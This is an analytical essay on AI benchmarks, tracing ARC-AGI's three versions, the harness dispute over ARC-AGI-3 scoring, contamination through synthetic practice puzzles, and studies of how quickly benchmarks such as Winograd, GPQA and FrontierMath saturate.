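In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prize money, to test whether general AI would need new ideas. The contest drew 1,430 teams, which submitted 17,789 entries (ARC Prize, 2024). The breakthrough was test-time training. A language model normally stops learning once its makers release it, but teams that used this method trained theirs further on each puzzle's examples, usually after multiplying the examples by rotating the grids or swapping the colours. A team called MindsAI reached 55.5% but did not publish its code, so first place went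 to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the Grand Prize.

Weeks later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase" in ability. OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% (GPT-3) to 5% (GPT-4o).

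OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, which is what those puzzles are for. The foundation had no version without that training for comparison, so it couldn't tell how much it had helped.

The foundation regards o3's result as the first time machines showed some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Its evidence is that language models without a reasoning stage, whatever their size, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, while reasoning models did well and then turned out to be good at programming. This counts in the benchmark's favour, because scores on most other tests had risen steadily with model size and gave no sign that anything was missing.

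### The trial-and-error objection

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud drew almost the opposite conclusion in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argue that ARC contains one specific type of problem, which a system can solve by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations. In their view, o3 did this too, and its score came from the computing power it could use for trials. Most problems outside the benchmark can't be solved this way. A surgeon or a diplomat can't try ten thousand plans and keep the one that works, and neither has a complete list of operations to combine. Pfister and Jud conclude that massive trial and error can't be the basis of general intelligence. By their definition, the more efficiently an agent achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge, the more intelligent it is. They also outline a benchmark with a much wider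 variety of tasks.

The example pairs in an ARC task let a solver check proposed rules as many times as needed, without penalty, before submitting an answer. The 2020 winner relied on this.

The claim about o3 is harder to establish, because OpenAI did not publish how the model works with the score. The effect of extra computing fits the claim. Using 172 times as much computing, or about seven and a half doublings, added 11.8 points, roughly 1.6 points per doubling. But people also solve more puzzles when they have more time, and nobody infers from this that they are guessing. Proposing a few sensible rules and checking them is also trial and error. The important difference is how many bad rules a solver has to try for each good one, which the ARC-AGI-1 score doesn't measure.

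Regardless of how o3 works, success on problems where answers can be checked without penalty is weak evidence of how it will do on problems where every attempt carries a penalty.

The foundation nearly agreed with Pfister and Jud about the method but disagreed about what it meant. A year after o3, it identified the main trend in its contest as the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a program for a puzzle, gets feedback on how well the program works, and repeatedly improves it. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "refinement is intelligence". Pfister and Jud would presumably say that refinement is what a system can do when somebody has given it an easy way to check its work.

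### A harder set of the same puzzles

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced both o3's result and the replacement benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. Released in March 2025, ARC-AGI-2 uses the same coloured grids but requires longer chains of reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that one shape in the grid stands for an instruction about another. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 on an average ARC-AGI-2 task.

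The new version also included the data on ordinary people that Chollet had lacked in 2019. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the foundation kept a task in its evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. Because two solvers were enough, every task could count as solvable even though the average person scored only 66%.

The revision worked at first. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum put o3 at about 3% on the new puzzles. When the foundation ran the released o3 models at their highest setting in April 2025, the models returned so few answers that ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* advised against quoting the scores.

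In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams competed, and the winning team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, solved 24.03% of the private set. The team generated large numbers of practice puzzles, trained a fairly small language model on them, and trained the model again on each test puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the approach cost about $0.20 per task. Other teams got competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and no general training on text.

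Commercial models, which have far more computing power behind them, were already further ahead. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the first two versions as effectively saturated. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. On ARC-AGI-1, ten of the entries since June have the same score, 98.5%, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

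The open contest took longer because teams must publish their code and run it without internet access, which excludes the commercial models. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set in the results of December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, nearly four times the winning score a year earlier. This earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

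### Signs that models had absorbed the puzzles

While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those numbers stand for in ARC. The test presents each grid as a table of numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours, so the model must have learned the colour code from its training data.

This doesn't mean that the hidden puzzles had leaked, since a model could have picked up the same colour code from the public puzzles or from the many web pages that discuss them. The *ARC-AGI-3* report treats a subtler form of contamination as the bigger concern. A company can ask a model to invent puzzles in the style of ARC, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, and train it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Millions of repetitions cover the range of possible puzzles so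 densely that a hidden puzzle will usually resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions, perhaps by accident. Its evidence for deliberate practice by the big companies is thin, since the colour code would also appear if a model had only read the public set. But the winning NVIDIA team openly trained on synthetic puzzles.

The same report says that no prior knowledge or learned habits help with ARC-AGI-1. That can't be right if training on millions of similar puzzles can remove the need to adapt to new ones. It would be fairer to say that nobody had enough relevant practice in 2019.

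Practice of this kind works even on secret puzzles if they resemble the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had 240 hidden puzzles and 1,120 public ones, all of which could serve as templates for the synthetic puzzles. For the third version, the foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### Games without instructions

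A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to try them, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy and teaches the basic mechanism, and later levels combine it with others.

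Like the earlier puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge. The designers also tested each pair of games for similarity. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. This test is a rough, practical counterpart to the program-length measures in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public and kept 135. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level for the game to qualify. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one. But OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

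### How the action-efficiency score works

Unlike the first two versions, ARC-AGI-3 takes effort into account, which it measures by the number of actions. Let a be the number of actions that the AI system takes to complete a level and h the human baseline, which is the middle result among the people who completed that level, ranked by actions. The score for the level is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

Suppose people need 20 actions. A system that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores (20/40)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores only 4%. The square makes inefficiency expensive. The limit of 1.15 stops a system that finds a two-action trick on one level from making up for failures elsewhere. (The report's prose gives the most that a level can earn as 115%, but its equation squares the limit, which allows about 132%.)

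Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the score for the game is

E = min[ (1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·S_k)/(1 + … + n) ]

The first term caps the score, so a system can't earn full marks on a game by playing only part of it very quickly. With five levels, the weights add up to 15. A system that completes three levels with twice the human number of actions gets (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15, or 10%. If it had used as many actions as people did on those levels, it would have got 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

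To save money, official runs stop a system once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, so a completed level earns at least about 4%. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels by weight. A score of 7.8% is much harder to interpret, because it could come from a model that plays about 8% of the levels as well as a person, or from one that completes every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as a person.

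Counting actions also partly answers Pfister and Jud, because trial and error now counts against the score. In a 2025 preview contest, held before the foundation had settled the design, the best entry scored 12.58% by learning which actions changed the picture and trying as many as it could. Both top entries relied partly on finding the right sequence by chance. For the final version, the foundation ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and required that they not get past any level after the first.

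Reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions, so once a system has worked out a game's rules, it can do its trial and error inside its own model of the game.

### What the two harnesses let a model keep

The other models at launch did no better than Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. By July, the official scores were 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's researchers found the 7.8% hard to believe because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness.

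At each turn the model receives the current picture, reasons privately, and replies with an action and any brief notes. The official harness passed that reply on to the next turn but discarded the private reasoning, including the model's plans and deductions, so the model had to work out much of the game again before every move.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, so early moves were lost. A picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold no more than about 42 pictures, while people take around 50 actions to complete one level in the public games.

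OpenAI's version kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. When the record grew too long, the model summarised it and continued from the summary, which is called compaction. On the public games, these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

In September the foundation adopted a similar arrangement as a second official condition, called the Provider Adapter harness. It named the original kind the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes the two by what a model can carry forward.

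| What happens between turns | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the visible reply | The model keeps those it chooses | The model keeps them |
| Private reasoning | Lost | Kept in a form the foundation can't read |
| A record that grows too long | Oldest messages deleted, in the July version | Summarised by the model |

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored much higher with the adapter (99.9%) than with the Standard harness (62.7%), as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Running the whole set with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

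Faisal gives the December figures for newer models. In the table, the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the foundation's running list of results. That list doesn't identify the harness, but its scores for the other three models match their adapter scores.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
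| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The choice of harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points with the Standard harness but loses by about 2 with the adapter. Whether the benchmark is saturated also depends on the harness. With the adapter, all four models score within 2.5 points of each other near the ceiling, while with the Standard harness more than 30 points separate the best from the worst.

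### The dispute over the fair test

The foundation had good reason to use a bare harness, which gave every model the same short instructions and no tools. Before launch, it had hired researchers to build cleverer harnesses around three public games, then tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness evidently contained a strategy that its builders had worked out and that suited only some games. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence without adding that of the people who had prepared it for the test, and it argued that a future general AI shouldn't need this kind of help.

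As a demonstration, the foundation published its own harness, which scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, just as the lookup table in the addition test returns stored answers.

OpenAI replied that a simple harness is not neutral. Its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT preserves, so a test that deletes this reasoning measures the models under conditions in which nobody uses them. OpenAI recommended comparing models in the settings customers get.

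The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a further disagreement over whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, the two companies' models were not tested under the same conditions, even with the common harness.

Chollet conceded the main point. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, which he distinguished from a harness built for ARC or containing knowledge of its format. He admitted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The foundation now uses one result to compare models under identical conditions and the other to show how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

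That is a sensible way to report the scores, but it doesn't settle which score better measures the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

### What a memory setting can change

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) gives the harness too much credit for the gap. The adapter contains no information about the games. With OpenAI's very similar harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% in July on the easier public games, whereas Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ones. Most of that improvement must come from the model.

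But the harness also makes a large difference to the score. GPT-5.6 Sol has at least three scores on the public games: 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, and 95.35% with Schema, a custom harness described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, were the same for all three. Schema has the model write down the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. Zeng and colleagues also reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which raised the figure somewhat.

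Of the two official scores, the one with the adapter is the fairer comparison with people, because the people in the human trials could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, though they had no notepad or computer. A player who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few written remarks to go on would do badly, but that wouldn't show that the player was poor at working out rules. The score with the Standard harness also depends on how well a model takes notes for a reader who remembers nothing else. That skill is useful for jobs too long for any memory, but the human trials didn't test it.

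Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this interpretation. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, while with the adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". At "none" the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. So preserved reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and how the harness handles the rest of the record probably matters a good deal. Testing the two features separately on Astra would settle the question, but the foundation has not published such a test.

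ARC-AGI-3 still measures something, but the gap of more than 30 points means that its Standard score combines at least two abilities, learning a game and keeping useful notes. Readers can't tell from a single percentage which of them limited a model. Forgetting may have caused some of the shortfall at launch, when the foundation reported that the best models were below 1% and many readers took this as a measure of how badly machines learn. It is impossible to say how much without running the old models again with the adapter.

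### A prediction that failed

The foundation had expected action efficiency to separate people from machines for longer, because it thought that even a model that eventually solved the games would need far more exploration than a person. But Astra, at its maximum setting and with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation now describes the pattern as nearly all-or-nothing, in that a model plays about as efficiently as a person if it has understood the game and flounders if it hasn't.

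To its credit, the foundation published the failed prediction in the same post as the result. The prediction followed fairly directly from the foundation's idea of intelligence as efficient learning and its belief that today's models learn inefficiently. By the benchmark's own measure, that belief no longer holds for these games.

However, the measure counts only actions, which the foundation chose as a stand-in for every kind of resource, including time and computing. Astra used fewer actions than the human players but cost much more. Its bill of $18,817 for the 55 games in the set comes to about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's advantage in actions was predictable from the scoring rule, which counts every action but not the thinking behind it.

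Astra invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps came next. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed this as the kind of explicit world model he had long argued AI would need. He still thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also regretted that outsiders know so little about how the system works.

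### Shifting goalposts, or a test that corrects itself

The foundation does not regard Astra as a general intelligence. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to release a fourth version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and coming up with new ones.

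A sceptic would see a familiar pattern in which the designers find something that people can do and machines can't, call it a missing part of intelligence, and look for something else when machines learn to do it. The foundation comes close to saying this itself, since it wants the series to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". The standard for the main prize stayed at 85%, but after o3 passed that figure on ARC-AGI-1, the contest moved to harder puzzles. The foundation also changed how it described the ARC-AGI-3 games, and each description was convenient at the time, though both can be true. In the spring of 2026, when models were failing, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said that the games make "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". In September, after the games had been solved, the foundation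 emphasised that they lack "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

The accusation of shifting the goalposts is partly unfair, because the foundation had said before seeing the result that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

The other reading is that the series improved as the thermometer did, with each version exposing a fault that the next one corrected. Much of the record supports this. Chollet had no proper human data in 2019, and ARC-AGI-2 supplied some. Training on look-alike puzzles undermined ARC-AGI-2, so ARC-AGI-3 has few public games and deliberately different hidden ones. The earlier versions ignored how efficiently a puzzle was solved, but the third counts actions. The dispute with OpenAI then revealed a fault in the harness, and the foundation added a second condition within weeks.

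ARC-AGI-3 also measured something that ARC-AGI-2 had missed. In the foundation's results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, since the table doesn't say which one each model used, but a harder version of the same test would be unlikely to separate them so widely.

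These are real corrections to the test, but it is harder to find a case where a result has corrected the theory. The foundation still defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When Astra learned the games more efficiently than most people, by the foundation's own measure, the foundation kept the definition and concluded that the games covered too small a range of skills. That may well be true, but nobody had said beforehand how wide a range would be enough, so a defender of the definition can give the same answer every time a system beats a benchmark.

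ARC-AGI-4 could improve on this if its designers stated in advance which result would count against their idea of intelligence. They will also have to explain how invention relates to Chollet's definition, which is about how efficiently a system acquires skills and leaves open whether having a new idea is an extreme case of this or a different ability. Otherwise they would be choosing invention because it seems to need intelligence and machines can't yet do it well, which is why the designers of chess programs once chose chess.

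## The record of benchmarks saturated soon after release

ARC's first version lasted about five years, its second a little over a year, and its third six months. Other benchmarks don't show such a steady decline. The table covers seven well-known ones, with FrontierMath split in two because its hardest problems came later. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE each average the scores on several English-language tasks. MMLU and GPQA, described earlier, consist of exam questions and graduate science questions respectively. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields, and FrontierMath consists of advanced mathematics problems.

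| Benchmark | Release | Early model score | Human or expert score | End date | Months | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd challenge | 2010 | 58% (2016) | about 95% | November 2019 | about 110 | – |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70 | 87 | June 2019 | 14 | – |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 90 | January 2021 | 20 | – |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | about 90% | December 2023 | 39 | – |
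| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | about 70% | September 2024 | 10 | 96.0% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Late 2024 | 2% | – | – | – | 50% (early 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | – | Not reached | over 20 | 65.0% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | June 2025 | 13% | – | September 2026 | 14 | 97.6% |

The end date is usually the month when a model first matched the human score. The best Winograd score in 2019 was still about five points below the human score, but the designers accepted that models had beaten the test. FrontierMath has no comparable human score, so its end date is the month when a model came close to 100%.

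The latest scores on GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored the 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Astra scored 57.2%. The announcement gives no scores for GLUE, SuperGLUE or MMLU.

A different end date for saturation would change the record a good deal. OpenAI's o1 passed the human experts on GPQA in September 2024 with about 78%, but the best score has since risen 18 points, so the benchmark was still useful long after that.

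### The Winograd challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of machine intelligence than the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. Its items are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, or because "it" is too small. People see at once that the first "it" is the trophy and the second is the suitcase. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right only half the time.

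Levesque and his colleagues believed that a machine would need common sense to do this, because people seem to use it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) looks back on that belief. Two of its five authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped to develop the challenge. Davis wrote most of the sentences, and he managed about three pairs an hour because each pair had to sound natural without giving away the answer through familiar combinations of words. Other researchers later found that 37 of the 273 standard sentences still gave it away. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. This wording gives away the answer because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees.

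Some researchers had doubts from the start. In February 2011 Hofstadter, who had made Bongard problems famous, warned Davis by email that the challenge would lead engineers to look for "clever tricks" instead of working on understanding. The language researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it.

The challenge stood for about nine years, and most of the progress came in the last one. The only formal contest, in 2016, used 60 similar pronoun problems, and the best of six entries scored 58%. Random guessing would do that well about one time in eight. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences to 2018, at 57.1%. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% by training a language model further on problems of this type. By November another team had reached 90.1%.

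Kocijan and his co-authors conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as its designers intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. The designers had assumed that a machine must do a task the same way people do. They had also decided not to ask for explanations, because they had no clear way to mark them. The review cites experiments in which existing models scored significantly lower after researchers tightened the marking and corrected for leftover hints.

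They could not have learned any of this from the 90.1% figure. They relied on how language models behaved elsewhere, which in 2022 still included giving many nonsensical answers to simple questions. Their assessment was fair for the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

### FrontierMath

Models progressed much faster on FrontierMath, although its problems are far harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched it in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI, and the best models solved about 2% of the problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author later wrote problems for the benchmark, describes a feeling at the launch that it would be safe for years and that machines would not get past 5%. Within months they scored 10 to 25%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*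 (2026) reports a best score of 24.83% in September 2025.

The 2% and 98% figures come from different problems, so they don't show progress on a single test. The 2% was on the original collection, now called Tiers 1 to 3, which runs from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 was added later, and Epoch AI completed its 50 problems on 30 June 2025, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru. Professors and postdocs wrote them as short research projects. Each answer is a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, which makes it practically impossible to guess and lets a computer mark it. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description, which said that some of the problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

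Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 non-public problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48, or 48%, with no limit on computation. Epoch AI's staff typed in the problems themselves, so the developers never saw them.

That May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that it addressed errors in 42% of problems. For Tier 4, Epoch AI's changelog lists 12 corrections and 7 removals, so 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version. Part of the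 rise from 48% in May to the 83.0% that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores on the corrected problems may therefore come from the corrections.

Astra scored 97.6% in September. This is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41, the number of problems that would count if Epoch AI again excluded two public samples from the remaining 43. On 12 September, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem no model had solved, and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated.

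Seeing problems early can't explain much of the rise in scores. OpenAI's funding gave it exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the others, a difference that Epoch AI did not find statistically significant. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the corrected tier.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* objects that a right final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound. That is true of any single item, but for Astra there is good evidence of sound reasoning from outside the benchmark. Its announcement came with a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The Winograd designers had no comparable evidence that the models of 2019 had common sense.

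FrontierMath already has a successor. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of them (3%), which is about the same as the initial scores on FrontierMath.

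### An index of saturation

Tier 4 was clearly saturated, with only one problem left to solve, but comparing dozens of benchmarks requires a rule. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. A benchmark that meets only the first condition has stagnated. The definition doesn't use human scores, because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably, as happened with GPQA.

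Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. Suppose these are 93% and 91% on a test of 500 items. Each score has the standard error given earlier for a random sample of items, and the standard error of the difference is

SE_Δ = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n ]

With n = 500, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so the 2-point gap is 1.17 standard errors. Statisticians usually require at least 1.96 before they treat a gap as real, so the lead may just be due to chance.

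Akhtar and colleagues then replace n with its square root. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the huge ones to look precise merely because of their size. The 500 items now count as about 22, the standard error grows to 8.1 points, and the gap shrinks to R = 2/8.1, or 0.25 standard errors. The last step turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

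S = exp(−R²)

S is 1 for a tie and near 0 for a wide gap. Here it is 0.94, which counts as "very high" saturation (0.9 or more). A value from 0.7 to 0.9 is "high". Using the real number of items instead would have given an S of 0.26, which is "low".

So the same two scores can indicate very high or low saturation, depending on how one counts the items. Using the square root of the number of items overstates the noise. With 500 items, the fifth model would have to be about 22 points behind a leader on 93% before the usual test could tell them apart, whereas 3.5 points are enough if all 500 are counted. But using the real number would make the index too strict. If five models were exactly equal in ability and their errors were independent, luck alone would typically put the first about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the fifth. The index at that gap is only 0.07, so five identical models would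 count as well separated.

When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full number, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. They add that most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. I trust the index to compare the saturation of two benchmarks, but much less to count how many are saturated.

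The formula also ignores the second half of the definition. It takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which progress has stalled can get the same index as one that has been solved. In the February version of the paper, LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the leading models scored only about 79%. In the same version, Akhtar and colleagues list five top scores on GPQA's hardest subset, from 82.9% to 87.7%. For those scores and the subset's 198 questions, the formula gives an index of about 0.88, yet the best score has since risen to 96.0%. In slides for the same study, Akhtar and Reuel mention ARC-AGI-1 as another case of stagnation that ended when a new kind of model arrived.

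### What saturated benchmarks had in common

The study covers 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly from those that big AI developers use in their reports. By the index, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 in the "very high" category. Twenty-three researchers also recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as their age, size, languages and who wrote the items, to find out what predicts saturation.

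Age and the number of items stood out among the properties studied. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The researchers write in the introduction that age and size "strongly predict" saturation, but in the results section they call the age trend modest and not statistically significant. Tests with more items were less saturated, even after the researchers accounted for the other properties. Part of this effect is built into the index, because for a given gap between scores, more items mean a smaller standard error and a lower S.

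Several expected safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citation count was not clearly linked to saturation once the researchers adjusted for age. Benchmarks with private test items were no less saturated than public ones, but only 8 of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

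Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by crowds of paid online workers. According to the February abstract, expert-curated benchmarks "resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones" and hiding test data had no protective effect. The June version for the ICML conference says that resilience to saturation "is impacted by expert-curation, not by public test data". This wording sounds more causal, but the main figures are the same in both versions, and the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older, so age may account for some of the difference. The June version also loosened the definition of saturation from further improvement being impossible to any further improvement being too small to detect, which is closer to what the index measures.

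### Thousands of less famous benchmarks

Developers' reports mention only a tiny fraction of the benchmarks that exist. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covered 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from the website Papers With Code. Neglect was the most common outcome, and only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more different dates.

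To see how scores develop, Ott and colleagues kept the cases with at least five successive records over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks and 1,079 curves, since some benchmarks use several scoring measures. They then had a program sort the curves by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long standstill, then a jump | 241 | 22% |

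The Winograd challenge has the third shape. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs, has the first, with years of gradual improvement.

The 35% is not comparable to the 48% that Akhtar and colleagues found. A curve can flatten because scores have reached the ceiling, because methods have stopped improving, or because researchers have lost interest, and the cause can't be determined from its shape. The selection rule also excludes benchmarks that nobody used, because they have too few results, and benchmarks that models beat in six months and everyone then abandoned, because their history is too short. Ott and colleagues estimate that the website held only about a third of all record-setting results, and their data end around 2021, before ChatGPT.

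### Whether benchmarks are falling faster

Many people believe that saturation is speeding up. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, found that AI is mastering new benchmarks faster than ever. Ott and colleagues also thought that quick saturation had become more pronounced in the years before 2022.

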